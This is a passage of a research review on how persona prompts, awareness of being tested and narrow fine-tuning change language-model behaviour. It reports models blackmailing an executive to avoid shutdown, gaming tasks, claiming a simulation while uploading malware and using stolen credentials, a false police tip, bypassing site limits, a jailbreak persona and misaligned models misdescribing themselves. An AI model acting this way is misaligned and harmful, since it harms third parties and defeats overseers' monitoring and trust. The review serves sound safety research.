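Agreeableness has a clearer effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 play the game repeatedly. They set one Big Five trait at a time to its highest or lowest value in the prompt and kept the other four at the model's self-reported levels.

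Hedrih (2026) reports in *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* that high agreeableness made all three models cooperate more, while the other traits had limited effects. Agreeableness also suits this task. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) cites research by Kagel and McGee in which the trait strongly predicted people's cooperation in a repeated version of the game.

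More cooperation wasn't always an improvement, because the older models became easier to exploit. GPT-5 cooperated more with partners who reciprocated than with those who didn't. A developer who wants a safe agent might not want one that keeps cooperating with a partner who cheats.

The models also cooperated more when the prompt included their own measured personality scores. If those scores described how the models already behaved, including them should have changed little. Any personality description in the prompt may therefore affect behaviour, so a test of a safe persona should include a control prompt of similar length that describes an ordinary character.

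*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with personas about risk. The agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, looked for food at one of nine locations. Higher-numbered locations offered more food but a greater chance that a predator would catch the agent, and the agents had to learn the danger by experience. Each persona stated an attitude to risk and an intention to seek or avoid it, following the Theory of Planned Behaviour. The table covers the last 60 of 120 rounds that the agents played alone.

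| Prompt | Average location | Rounds in which the predator caught the agent | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 4.26 | 23.8% | 11.6 |
| Averse to risk | 3.11 | 14.5% | 7.7 |
| Neutral | 4.45 | 26.6% | 12.1 |
| Drawn to risk | 7.18 | 58.1% | 14.7 |

The cautious persona reduced captures by 39% compared with no persona, and the effect lasted through 60 rounds. It also reduced the agents' reward by about a third. The researchers picked these three personas from eight because they were far apart, so a typical persona would probably make less difference. However, risk-taking rose in the expected order across all eight.

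The reckless persona moved the agents' average location by 2.9 steps and the cautious one moved it by 1.2. The default agents were already somewhat more cautious than people, whose average was 4.94, and had less room to move in that direction. A safe persona will often leave similarly little room for change, since it resembles the default assistant.

The cautious agents also became less cautious when the researchers paired agents and used the midpoint of each pair's two choices. Both agents moved towards their partner, but the more cautious one moved further, whereas in human pairs the bolder partner did.

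Newsham and Prince (2025), in *Personality-Driven Decision-Making in LLM-Based Autonomous Agents*, generated 500 daily schedules containing tasks such as answering emails and having lunch, and had an agent repeatedly choose which task to do next. A one-line persona described the agent as high or low on one trait, as in "Imagine you are an extraverted person, characterised by being outgoing, energetic, public." The agents chose their tasks in an order that fitted the assigned trait. This is a real change in behaviour, but an easy one, because the agent had to finish every task and no order did any harm.

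### Safety and honesty instructions

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested a persona much closer to what a safety-minded developer would write. Their "Safety Monitor" raised the share of harmful requests that a model refused from 53.2% to 70.9% on JailbreakBench, a collection of attempts to get around safety training. The model therefore complied with 38% fewer of the requests. A minimal version of the persona raised refusals by 8.9 points, half as much.

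In one example, a user asks the model to play "ChadGPT", a character free of all restrictions. The model plays along unless it has been given the safety monitor persona, in which case it refuses and explains that its purpose is to keep the environment safe. Refusing harmful requests is a large part of a safety monitor's job, so assigning this persona comes close to naming the behaviour being measured.

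Two models that developers had trained further on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1 refused none of the harmful requests, with or without the persona. Hu and colleagues suggest that the extra training had erased the models' safety training, so the persona had nothing to strengthen.

Personas can also have drawbacks. Hu and colleagues found that longer descriptions of experts lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 71.6% to 66.3%. A higher refusal rate is an improvement only if the model still helps with harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on JailbreakBench.

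Honesty is harder to test, since a false answer may just be a mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Ren and colleagues, separates lies from mistakes by first asking a model a question neutrally, several times and in different ways, to establish what it believes. It then gives the model a prompt that pressures it to say something else, and counts an answer that contradicts the earlier one as a lie. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that some of these prompts give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user a different story, while others ask it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods.

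Ren and colleagues added an instruction to respond "in a way that is honest and truthful" before the existing system prompt. Honesty scores rose by 12.2% for Llama 2 7B and 8.8% for Llama 2 13B, but the models still lied a lot. These are small, old models, so newer ones might follow the instruction better. Some of the gain may also come from the models avoiding questions, because the score counts any response that isn't a lie as honest.

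The instruction specified the right behaviour, but the rest of the prompt still pushed the model to lie. One alternative is to change the model's internal activity directly instead of prompting it. On the same two Llama 2 models, one such method raised honesty by 6.6% and 13.1%, so it was not consistently better than the instruction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports larger gains on the newer Llama 3.3 70B, from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2% depending on the method. It does not include an honesty prompt for comparison.

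Models were much better at reporting a particular lie than at describing their general character. After GPT-4o answered under pressure, Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked whether it had been honest. Its replies matched the benchmark's label in 83.6% of the clear cases. The model could look back at a specific statement in the conversation, which is easier than predicting how it will behave later.

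In Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, models acting on their own managed email for a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Many blackmailed him. Telling them not to harm people or use private affairs as leverage made blackmail less common but didn't stop it.

In later tests with similar scenarios, a short safety instruction nearly eliminated blackmail in some models but hardly affected it in others. It also sometimes worked well against one harmful act and poorly against another in the same model. The newest Claude and GPT models almost never blackmail anyone in these scenarios, even without the instruction, though some may recognise the scenarios as tests.

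Anthropic attributes part of its models' improvement to training. Training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advises users on ethical dilemmas was enough to reduce the rate of agentic misalignment to zero. The effect generalised from advice about users' decisions to the model's own decisions in the test. Developers hope a safe persona prompt will generalise in the same way, but the prompting experiments provide much less evidence that it does.

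### How deeply a model adopts a persona

A model can also take on a character's name and voice without its values. Berczi, Kim and colleagues built Personascope (2026) to measure the two separately. It puts a model through 30 test items, and GPT-4.1 judges the answers. The results give two scores from 0 to 1:

- **Persona-adoption depth** measures how firmly the model identifies as the character. One item tells it to step out of any role and say what it really is, and the score is higher if it stays in character.
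- **Value drift** measures how far the character changes the model's answers where values matter, mostly by looking at whether it refuses harmful requests and gives ethical advice.

The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in several ways. When they put example answers in the conversation, the model introduced itself as Voldemort but refused to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. When they used a two-sentence system prompt, it introduced itself in much the same way but suggested turning the public against the journalists. Asking the model who it was would not have revealed this difference.

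The effect of the same character also varied widely between models. With a system prompt for Voldemort, Llama 3.3 70B reached a depth of 0.96 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.35. Claude seldom refused outright to answer questions about its identity, but it remained much more like its usual self than Llama did.

No persona produced high drift in values unless the model adopted it deeply. Berczi and colleagues conclude that behaviour doesn't change unless the model takes on the identity. That may be true of fictional characters, but a plain instruction to be honest changes behaviour without giving the model an identity to adopt.

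Personascope is less useful for testing safe personas, because value drift measures only movement towards harm. Marie Curie was a harmless comparison persona, and models adopted it deeply with almost no drift. A persona that made a model safer would get the same near-zero score as one that did nothing. To detect an improvement, the test would need situations in which the model often misbehaves without the persona.

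The scores also depend on how the researchers word their questions. When they replaced leading questions with open ones, the rate at which Voldemort justified his knowledge in character fell from 0.94 to 0.55. They now use the open versions, but most of their results come from only eight answers per item.

### Why some personas change behaviour

The experiments used different models and measures, so their results can't show exactly what makes a persona work. They do suggest that wording matters:

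| What the prompt describes | Behaviour measured | How directly the prompt names it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness (Han and colleagues) | Giving in to a user's opinion | Not directly | Little change |
| Self-regulation (Han and colleagues) | Turning over risky cards | Not directly | No reliable change |
| Agreeableness (Sakai and colleagues) | Cooperating in a repeated game | Closely related | More cooperation |
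| Avoiding risk (Okada, Garg and colleagues) | Choosing safer locations | Directly | 39% fewer captures |
| Monitoring safety (Hu and colleagues) | Refusing harmful requests | Almost directly | Refusals up from 53.2% to 70.9% |
| Being honest (Ren and colleagues) | Lying under pressure | Directly | Some improvement, much lying left |

Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) ran a better test in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, because they changed the wording but kept the task the same. They wrote three investigation games with the same structure but different stories, about a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a stolen diamond. In each game, the agent could read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move around. Three models played every game with each of ten personas, such as "social and collaborative" or "big-picture".

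The story explained 5 to 31 times more of the variation in how much agents read, talked and ran tests than the persona did. Agents talked more in the medical story, read more in the computer story and ran more tests in the crime story, even though this often didn't help them solve the case. Personas did matter within a single story. In the outbreak game, Llama's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. But a program trained to recognise the ten personas from behaviour in one game was right only 10.4% of the time in another, when guessing would be right 10% of the time.

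Personas carried over best when they described something the agent could do. An agent that "prefers learning through conversation" can choose to talk in any of the games, while "high-level thinking" doesn't point to a particular action. When Wang and colleagues rewrote one of the successful personas to remove the words about actions but keep its psychological meaning, its consistency across stories fell by 95%.

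They also report that personas with more consistent behavioural habits were more consistent overall, and that the number of habits accounted for 65% of the differences. This is weaker evidence than the rewriting experiment, because they identified the habits from the same behaviour they were trying to explain. The rewriting experiment should still be repeated with more personas and with behaviour that matters for safety.

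If the finding holds, "Ask before deleting files" should change an agent's behaviour more reliably than "You are prudent". But it is hardly a persona, and it doesn't cover sending emails or spending money. Developers like broad traits because they can't list every mistake an agent might make, but broad traits have the weakest record of changing behaviour that the prompt doesn't mention. To see whether a persona adds anything to a list of rules, a developer could compare the two on actions that neither mentions.

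The effect of task length is less clear. The foraging agents stayed cautious through 120 rounds, but they faced much the same choice in each one. Newsham and Prince repeated the persona before every decision, and Wang and colleagues cleared the conversation between stages and added a short reminder at each one. Most of the other tests lasted only a few exchanges. These experiments don't show whether a persona stated once at the start would still affect an agent's decisions after hours of varied work. Repeating it at each step is an easy precaution, but a persona that needs constant repetition is working more like an instruction than a lasting disposition.

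## How behaviour changes when a model thinks it is being tested

Most of the persona experiments measured behaviour in short, artificial tasks. A model that recognises such a task as a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, just as people's maximum performance can exceed their typical performance. Salecha and colleagues found that models' self-ratings improve when they can recognise a personality survey, and their actions could improve in the same way. Job applicants always know they are being assessed, so rather than hide the test, psychologists have tried to convince people that faking won't work.

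### Warnings and the bogus pipeline

An employer can tell applicants that the questionnaire detects faking and that anyone caught will be disqualified. In 2003, Stephen Dwight and John Donovan pooled experiments on such warnings and found that the warnings lowered scores by an average of .23 standard deviations, about half the gap in conscientiousness between applicants and people with no job at stake. Warnings tended to work better when they mentioned both detection and a penalty.

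The threat of detection is partly a bluff, because lie scales are poor at identifying individual fakers. Warnings can also change what a questionnaire measures. Nicholas Vasilopoulos and colleagues reported in 2005 that personality scores were more closely related to cognitive ability when people were warned that their answers would be checked. This may be because a warned applicant has to work out how much she can safely exaggerate. A warning may also make an honest applicant feel accused, or lead her to rate herself lower to be safe.

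Edward Jones and Harold Sigall took the bluff much further in 1971 with the *bogus pipeline*. They attached people to an impressive machine and told them that it read their true attitudes from tiny muscle movements. To convince them, the researchers made the machine appear to detect answers they had secretly copied from a questionnaire each person had filled out earlier. They then asked people to guess what the machine would show on new questions. Someone who believes in the machine has little reason to lie, since a flattering guess would make her look dishonest or ignorant of herself.

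Sigall and Richard Page used the method with white American students, who described Black Americans less favourably when attached to the machine than when giving ordinary ratings. In 1993, Neal Roese and David Jamieson reviewed 31 bogus pipeline studies and found that the method reliably reduced socially desirable answers.

Less flattering answers aren't necessarily true, since a nervous person might confess to more prejudice than he has. In 1978, Belinda Quigley-Fernandez and James Tedeschi dealt with this by having an accomplice give participants inside information about a test, so the researchers knew what an honest answer would be. Participants were more likely to admit later that they had been told if they were attached to the fake lie detector. But the method requires equipment, time and an elaborate lie, which makes it unsuitable for hiring. American law also bars most private employers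 from screening applicants with lie detectors.

The closest common equivalent of a warning for a language model is an instruction not to cheat, though it carries no threat of detection. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models eight tasks they could cheat on, for example by recording invalid sales to reach a quota. Telling the models not to use the particular trick reduced cheating in every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which rarely cheated anyway. Cheating fell almost to zero in the sales task but much less in the coding tasks.

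A real threat of detection would also have the drawback of telling the model that it is being tested, as would a bogus pipeline in which researchers claim to read its thoughts. By contrast, when researchers questioned Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, about an attack it had carried out on real computer systems, Anthropic found that it admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers. That assurance resembles a promise of confidentiality, but Anthropic treats the change in the model's answers as a sign that they were unreliable and doesn't assume that the private ones were true.

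### Asking a model whether it was a test

Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by showing a model a conversation and asking whether it came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 conversations, 413 of them from tests. It scored each model by AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test conversation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives .5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored from .76 to .89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer.

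The format of a conversation gave some clue to whether it was a test. About 76% of the test conversations were chats rather than longer tasks with tools, compared with 56% of the real ones. A model that called every chat a test and everything else real would therefore score .5 + (.76 − .56)/2 = .60. The models scored much higher, but they may also have relied on other accidental differences.

The wording of the question also mattered, and the best questions for one model could work poorly on another. In a separate comparison of six models, the identity of the model that had written a real conversation explained 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. Every model judged the conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be most like real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend using real conversations written by models from the same family as the one being assessed.

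This method measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but a model with that ability may never consider the question while working. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined both whether models could recognise a test when asked and whether they considered the possibility unprompted. It studied four models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, mainly to find out whether they would sabotage safety research.

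### Counting spontaneous remarks

The usual way to find out whether a model considers the question unprompted is to have another model search its reasoning for remarks such as "this may be a test". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that assesses advanced models, compared the two measures in successive versions of Claude. Anthropic published the results in its system card for Opus 4.6, and Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report these figures from it:

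| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The model's remarks about being tested fell by about four-fifths while its ability to identify tests more than tripled, so counting remarks alone would give a misleading measure of evaluation awareness. Opus 4.6 may have recognised tests while working and not mentioned it, or it may have recognised them only when the question made it look back. Asking afterwards can't separate the two, because the question changes what the model is thinking about.

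Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found very few remarks about testing in their tasks and treat the count as a lower bound. Models don't write down everything that influences them, and many developers show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. A low count is therefore weak evidence that a safe persona was tested under realistic conditions, but a high count is more useful because it at least shows that the model raised the possibility of a test.

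### Reading internal activity

In principle, researchers could avoid both problems by looking for signs of recognition inside the model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of short prompts, with one in each pair saying that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They recorded the model's internal activity, *a*, as a long list of numbers for each prompt and averaged the differences:

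$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a_i^{\text{user}} - a_i^{\text{evaluator}}\right)$$

The result is a direction, *v*, in the model's activity. If the activity for a new prompt points along *v*, the model is processing the prompt more like a message from a user than one from an evaluator, and the opposite direction means the reverse.

In all six open models tested, this readout distinguished real conversations from test questions with an AUROC above .7 in the part of the network where it worked best. But the models seldom mentioned being tested, and a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The readout hardly predicted which answers would contain such a sign, with correlations no higher than .19.

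That low correlation is less surprising than it looks. When a proportion *p* of answers contain a remark, even a perfect readout can reach a rank correlation of only about

$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

The limit is .41 for the model that mentioned testing most often (in 6.1% of answers) and .07 for the one that mentioned it least often (in 0.17%). The experiment shows that remarks miss most of whatever the readout detects, but it can't show that the two are unrelated. The readout may also be detecting something other than recognition of a test, since real users' messages differ in style from benchmark questions.

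Donnelly and colleagues wanted a test case where they knew the right answer, so they trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it believed it was being tested. They then trained it to stop discussing tests in its reasoning, and tried to predict the sign from the model's activity earlier in the reply. They used three kinds of readout, none of which had information about what the sign meant.

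None of the three kinds of readout was reliable. The best of each kind had a typical AUROC between .63 and .72 across four sets of prompts, and all three were close to chance on one set. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of many versions. However, the results come from one artificially trained model, and its habit of adding a sign may not work the same way as natural recognition.

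The trained model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but to only 5.0% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. When the researchers told it that it was being evaluated, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. A model may therefore treat an exam as a test but a safety test as an ordinary request, which would make the safety test more informative.

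### Changing what the model thinks

A model's ability to recognise a test matters for safety only if it changes how the model behaves. Researchers have investigated this by *steering* models (adding a direction like *v* to their internal activity as they write) and by inserting or deleting thoughts about testing in their reasoning.

Some models behaved worse when researchers made them less aware that they were being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from thoughts of being tested sometimes made it more likely to misbehave when a scenario tempted it to. Donnelly and colleagues review several other experiments. In one, by Schoen and colleagues, adding or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often models took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem found that steering changed behaviour by different amounts in different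 models, and not always in the same direction. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found at most small effects when they edited the reasoning of open models.

Differences in method may explain some of this disagreement. Deleting the sentence "this looks like a test" doesn't necessarily remove the recognition behind it, so editing could miss an effect that steering would reveal. Steering can produce a misleading effect by disrupting the model more generally. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering made Qwen3-32B return empty responses in some cases. If a steered model misbehaves more, researchers should check whether equally strong steering in a random direction has the same effect.

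A model might also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested, because nothing it does in a simulation harms anyone. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which models committed serious misconduct while believing, or at least saying, that they were being tested. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

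Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public site most Python programmers install packages from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used stolen credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model wrote throughout that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic first accepted this explanation. It later changed the evidence and reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the earlier conversation were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and that the company should not have made such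 strong claims about what Claude believed based on what it said.

Counting a model's remarks about being tested is an unreliable way to measure whether it recognises a test. Opus 4.6 apparently mentioned tests less often than it could recognise them, whereas Mythos 5 kept mentioning a simulation when there was none. Such remarks can also be excuses, and they can mislead others. Anthropic found that a monitor reading Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the attack by accepting the model's claim that nothing was real.

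In a later simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such an action only after stating that the setting was simulated, which was true this time. In a real setting, they might refuse, or they might reason their way into the same mistake as Mythos 5.

The direction of the effect probably depends on what kind of test the model thinks it is in. If it thinks someone is judging its honesty, it has a reason to be more honest. If it thinks it is playing a game with a fictional opponent, it may do things it would otherwise avoid.

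### Unintended actions on real websites

Researchers can avoid relying on artificial tests by observing what models do when nobody has designed a test of the behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of behaviour on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the practical harm minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the security incidents.

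Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false police tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

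Cases like this prove that a model can do something in a real setting, which is valuable when pre-release tests gave no sign of it. Developers can also use them to decide what to test next. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried a security exercise with no permitted solution, so it has added one to its pre-release tests.

Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks, so it may have treated the police form as one more exercise when it submitted a tip. If so, thinking that the task wasn't real made its behaviour worse. But it might have submitted the same tip for a user who asked it to try out the page. We can't tell why it acted as it did without similar runs in which only the apparent purpose differs.

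We also can't work out how often a model does such things when it has the opportunity, because reports of incidents rarely include the number of runs in which it could have done the same thing, including those in which it behaved well. For its September assessment, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four it already knew about. Most of those transcripts presumably gave Claude no opportunity to attack a real system, so dividing four by 481 million doesn't give the chance that it will attack one when it can.

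For the same reason, the October report is not evidence for or against safe personas. Even if every model involved had been told to be cautious, the prompt might have prevented many other incidents.

### Testing a safe persona in two settings

A developer can separate the effect of a persona prompt from the effect of a project looking like a test by varying both. Suppose she again counts how many planted mistakes a coding assistant reports, and includes the prompt "You are honest and cautious" in half the runs. In each half, she makes some projects look like tests, with a tidy exercise, a fictional company and a mention of scoring. She makes the others look like ordinary work, with a messy repository and a hurried user. She keeps the mistakes and their difficulty the same throughout.

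These invented results show why she needs all four conditions. The numbers are percentages of planted mistakes that the assistant reports.

| Test-like, no prompt | Test-like, with prompt | Ordinary, no prompt | Ordinary, with prompt | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 60 | 80 | The prompt helps in both settings |
| 60 | 80 | 50 | 50 | The prompt helps only when the work looks like a test |
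| 75 | 75 | 55 | 55 | The assistant does better in tests, and the prompt does nothing |
| 95 | 95 | 55 | 75 | The prompt helps in ordinary work, but the test is too easy to show it |
| 50 | 70 | 70 | 70 | The assistant is careless when the work seems unreal, and the prompt corrects this |

If the developer tried the prompt only on test-like projects, the first two rows would look identical, even though the prompt is worth using in one and nearly worthless in the other. In the fourth row, they would discard a useful prompt.

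The important quantity is the difference between the prompt's two effects. In the second row, it is

$$(80 - 60) - (50 - 50) = 20 \text{ percentage points}$$

With 400 independent planted mistakes in each condition, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.50 \times 0.50}{400}} = 0.047$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 29 points, so the prompt clearly works better in the test-like projects. Smaller differences take many runs to detect, because a difference between two effects needs roughly twice as many runs per condition as a single effect of the same size, and there are four conditions instead of two.

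The design also depends on whether the assistant notices the difference between the settings. To check, the developer can take a sample of runs from each condition and ask the model whether they were tests, waiting until the work is complete so that the question can't influence it. Suppose the assistant identifies 60% of the test-like projects as tests and 20% of the ordinary ones. If recognition raises reporting by 20 percentage points, the two settings will differ by only (0.60 − 0.20) × 20 = 8 points. A small difference could therefore mean that the settings were too similar, even though recognition has a large effect.

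She should make this check with and without the persona prompt, because a line telling the assistant to be honest may itself make the setting look like an honesty test. A control prompt of the same length about something unrelated, such as formatting code, would help to show whether any unusual instruction has the same effect.

Telling the model that the work is real may not be enough. When Donnelly and colleagues told their trained model that it was in deployment, it still marked 98.3% of its MMLU answers as tests. Telling it that this was not an evaluation reduced the figure to 0.1%. But they had trained that model to respond to its evaluation status, and another model might treat the denial as a sign of a test. It is probably safer to change the project itself than its description in the prompt.

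The most convincing ordinary setting is real use, where the assistant has no artificial test to recognise. A developer could add the persona prompt to a random half of real coding sessions and compare how often users in each half later find mistakes that the assistant failed to mention. She wouldn't know about every mistake, as she would if she had planted them, and she would have to limit the comparison to behaviour that does users little harm. But she would have a comparison group, which incident reports lack.

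## What models trained to misbehave say about themselves

A developer can plant mistakes in a project to know what an honest report should contain, and researchers can also plant a fault in the model itself to see whether a questionnaire detects it. Psychologists call this a *known-groups* design. They give a test to people whose true standing they already know and check whether the scores tell them apart. The MMPI's designers could compare psychiatric patients with people who had no diagnosis. To check an honesty questionnaire for job applicants this way, an employer would need groups of proven liars and proven truth-tellers. Volunteers told to lie couldn't stand in for the liars, because they would only be following instructions.

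Language models make this much easier. Researchers can train one of two copies of a model to behave badly, confirm that it does, and then ask both copies about themselves. The copies differ only in the extra training.

### How narrow training produces broad misbehaviour

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Other researchers have since produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and wrong answers to trivia questions.

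Marks, Lindsey and Olah explain this by arguing that someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is probably malicious in other ways too, so training on such code pushes the Assistant towards a malicious character. If they are right, we might expect the model to describe itself as malicious as well.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this on three sizes of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned the models on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then tried to repair them with correct answers or secure code. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The behaviour score uses the worst of ten answers to each question.

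| Model | Behaviour | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | .07 | .04 |
| After wrong trivia answers | .71 | .62 |
| After insecure code | .39 | .36 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct answers | .43 | .14 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | .24 | .23 |

Across 15 models, behaviour and self-ratings correlated at .79. Much of that correlation comes from the large gap between the original and misaligned models on both measures. But the models in the third and fourth rows were about equally harmful, and the repaired ones rated themselves much more favourably. The repair had improved their self-descriptions more than their behaviour, mainly in the two smaller sizes. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated the repair's success.

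### Misaligned models that call themselves aligned

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, compared more kinds of harmful training. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six sets of examples and asked each copy 350 questions about subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous activities. A second model rated each answer from 1 to 5, and answers rated above 3 counted as harmful.

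The researchers then showed each copy descriptions of two AI systems, one clearly aligned and one clearly misaligned, and asked which it resembled more. In another task, they showed it one of its own answers beside an invented answer of the opposite kind, and asked which it was more likely to give. They repeated both tasks with Llama 3.1 70B.

| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries (Qwen) | Chose the misaligned description (Qwen) | Chose the misaligned description (Llama) | Recognised its own harmful answers (Llama) |
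|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 95% | 90% |
| Extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 81% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 76% | 67% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% | 1% | 25% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% | 14% | 41% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the first three *coherent-persona* models, because they misbehave and say so, and the last three *inverted-persona* models, because they misbehave but identify with the aligned system. The security model gave harmful answers to more questions than any other Qwen copy, yet never chose the misaligned description.

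The harmful percentages look worse than the models' ordinary behaviour, because one bad answer in ten is enough to count. If a model answers every question harmfully with probability *p*, the share of questions with at least one harmful answer in ten tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{10}$$

With *p* = .10, this comes to 65%, the figure for insecure code. Real questions differ in how much harm they provoke, so the true average rate is higher than 10%, but the insecure-code model may still have answered most questions harmlessly. Choosing the aligned description would then be somewhat defensible. It is less defensible for the security model, because its 97% requires an average rate of at least about 30%.

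In the recognition task, the insecure-code copy of Qwen picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was safe and 14% of the time when it was harmful. The average is about 56%, hardly better than guessing. The model usually chose the safe answer, whichever one it had written. That would be a reasonable policy for a model that usually answers safely, but it doesn't show that the model can recognise its own harmful answers.

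### Faking good or poor self-knowledge

Inverted-persona models are the closest parallel to an applicant who fakes good. Researchers have confirmed that these models behave badly, yet the models describe themselves favourably and disown their harmful answers. But unlike the applicant, they may not have a less flattering honest answer to hide.

One of the other tasks gives some evidence against concealment. Weckauff and colleagues asked each model to predict how harmful a judge would find its answer, both before writing it and after seeing it. All six models predicted scores that were too low for their harmful answers and too high for their harmless ones. If the inverted-persona models were hiding something, they should have underrated their harmful answers more than the coherent-persona models did, but the two groups did not differ notably. The models made the same errors when rating other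 models' answers, which they had no obvious reason to defend. However, guesses that cluster around the middle of the scale would also produce this pattern, so the task may be too crude to reveal concealment.

A simpler explanation is that post-training taught the model how an assistant describes itself, and fine-tuning on bad legal advice changed the advice without changing that description. Weckauff and colleagues found some support for this in the models' internal activity, where the direction that distinguished harmful from harmless answers was nearly at right angles to the one that distinguished unfavourable from favourable self-ratings. But this was also true of the coherent-persona models, so it can't explain why only some models describe themselves as misaligned. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also usually close to a right angle by chance.

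The coherent-persona models don't necessarily have better self-knowledge. A model that has taken on a malicious character can call itself malicious because the character would say so. In another experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned models on 600 examples of an assistant claiming to be conscious, then gave them the harmful training. The consciousness training raised the models' self-rated misalignment but barely changed how often they gave harmful answers.

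Researchers could test for deliberate faking by telling an inverted-persona model in some runs that developers will retrain it if it admits to being misaligned, and in others that an admission will have no consequences. If the model described itself more favourably only when threatened with retraining, faking would become more plausible, but if its answers stayed the same, poor self-knowledge would be the better explanation.

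Self-ratings can still be a useful warning sign. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the inverted-persona copies of Qwen rated themselves between .28 and .41, compared with .04 for the original model. A developer comparing ratings before and after training would have noticed a change in all six copies, while the choice between two descriptions missed three. A copy trained on *good* advice would be a better baseline than the original, since any further training might move the ratings.

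### Playing a villain and being trained into one

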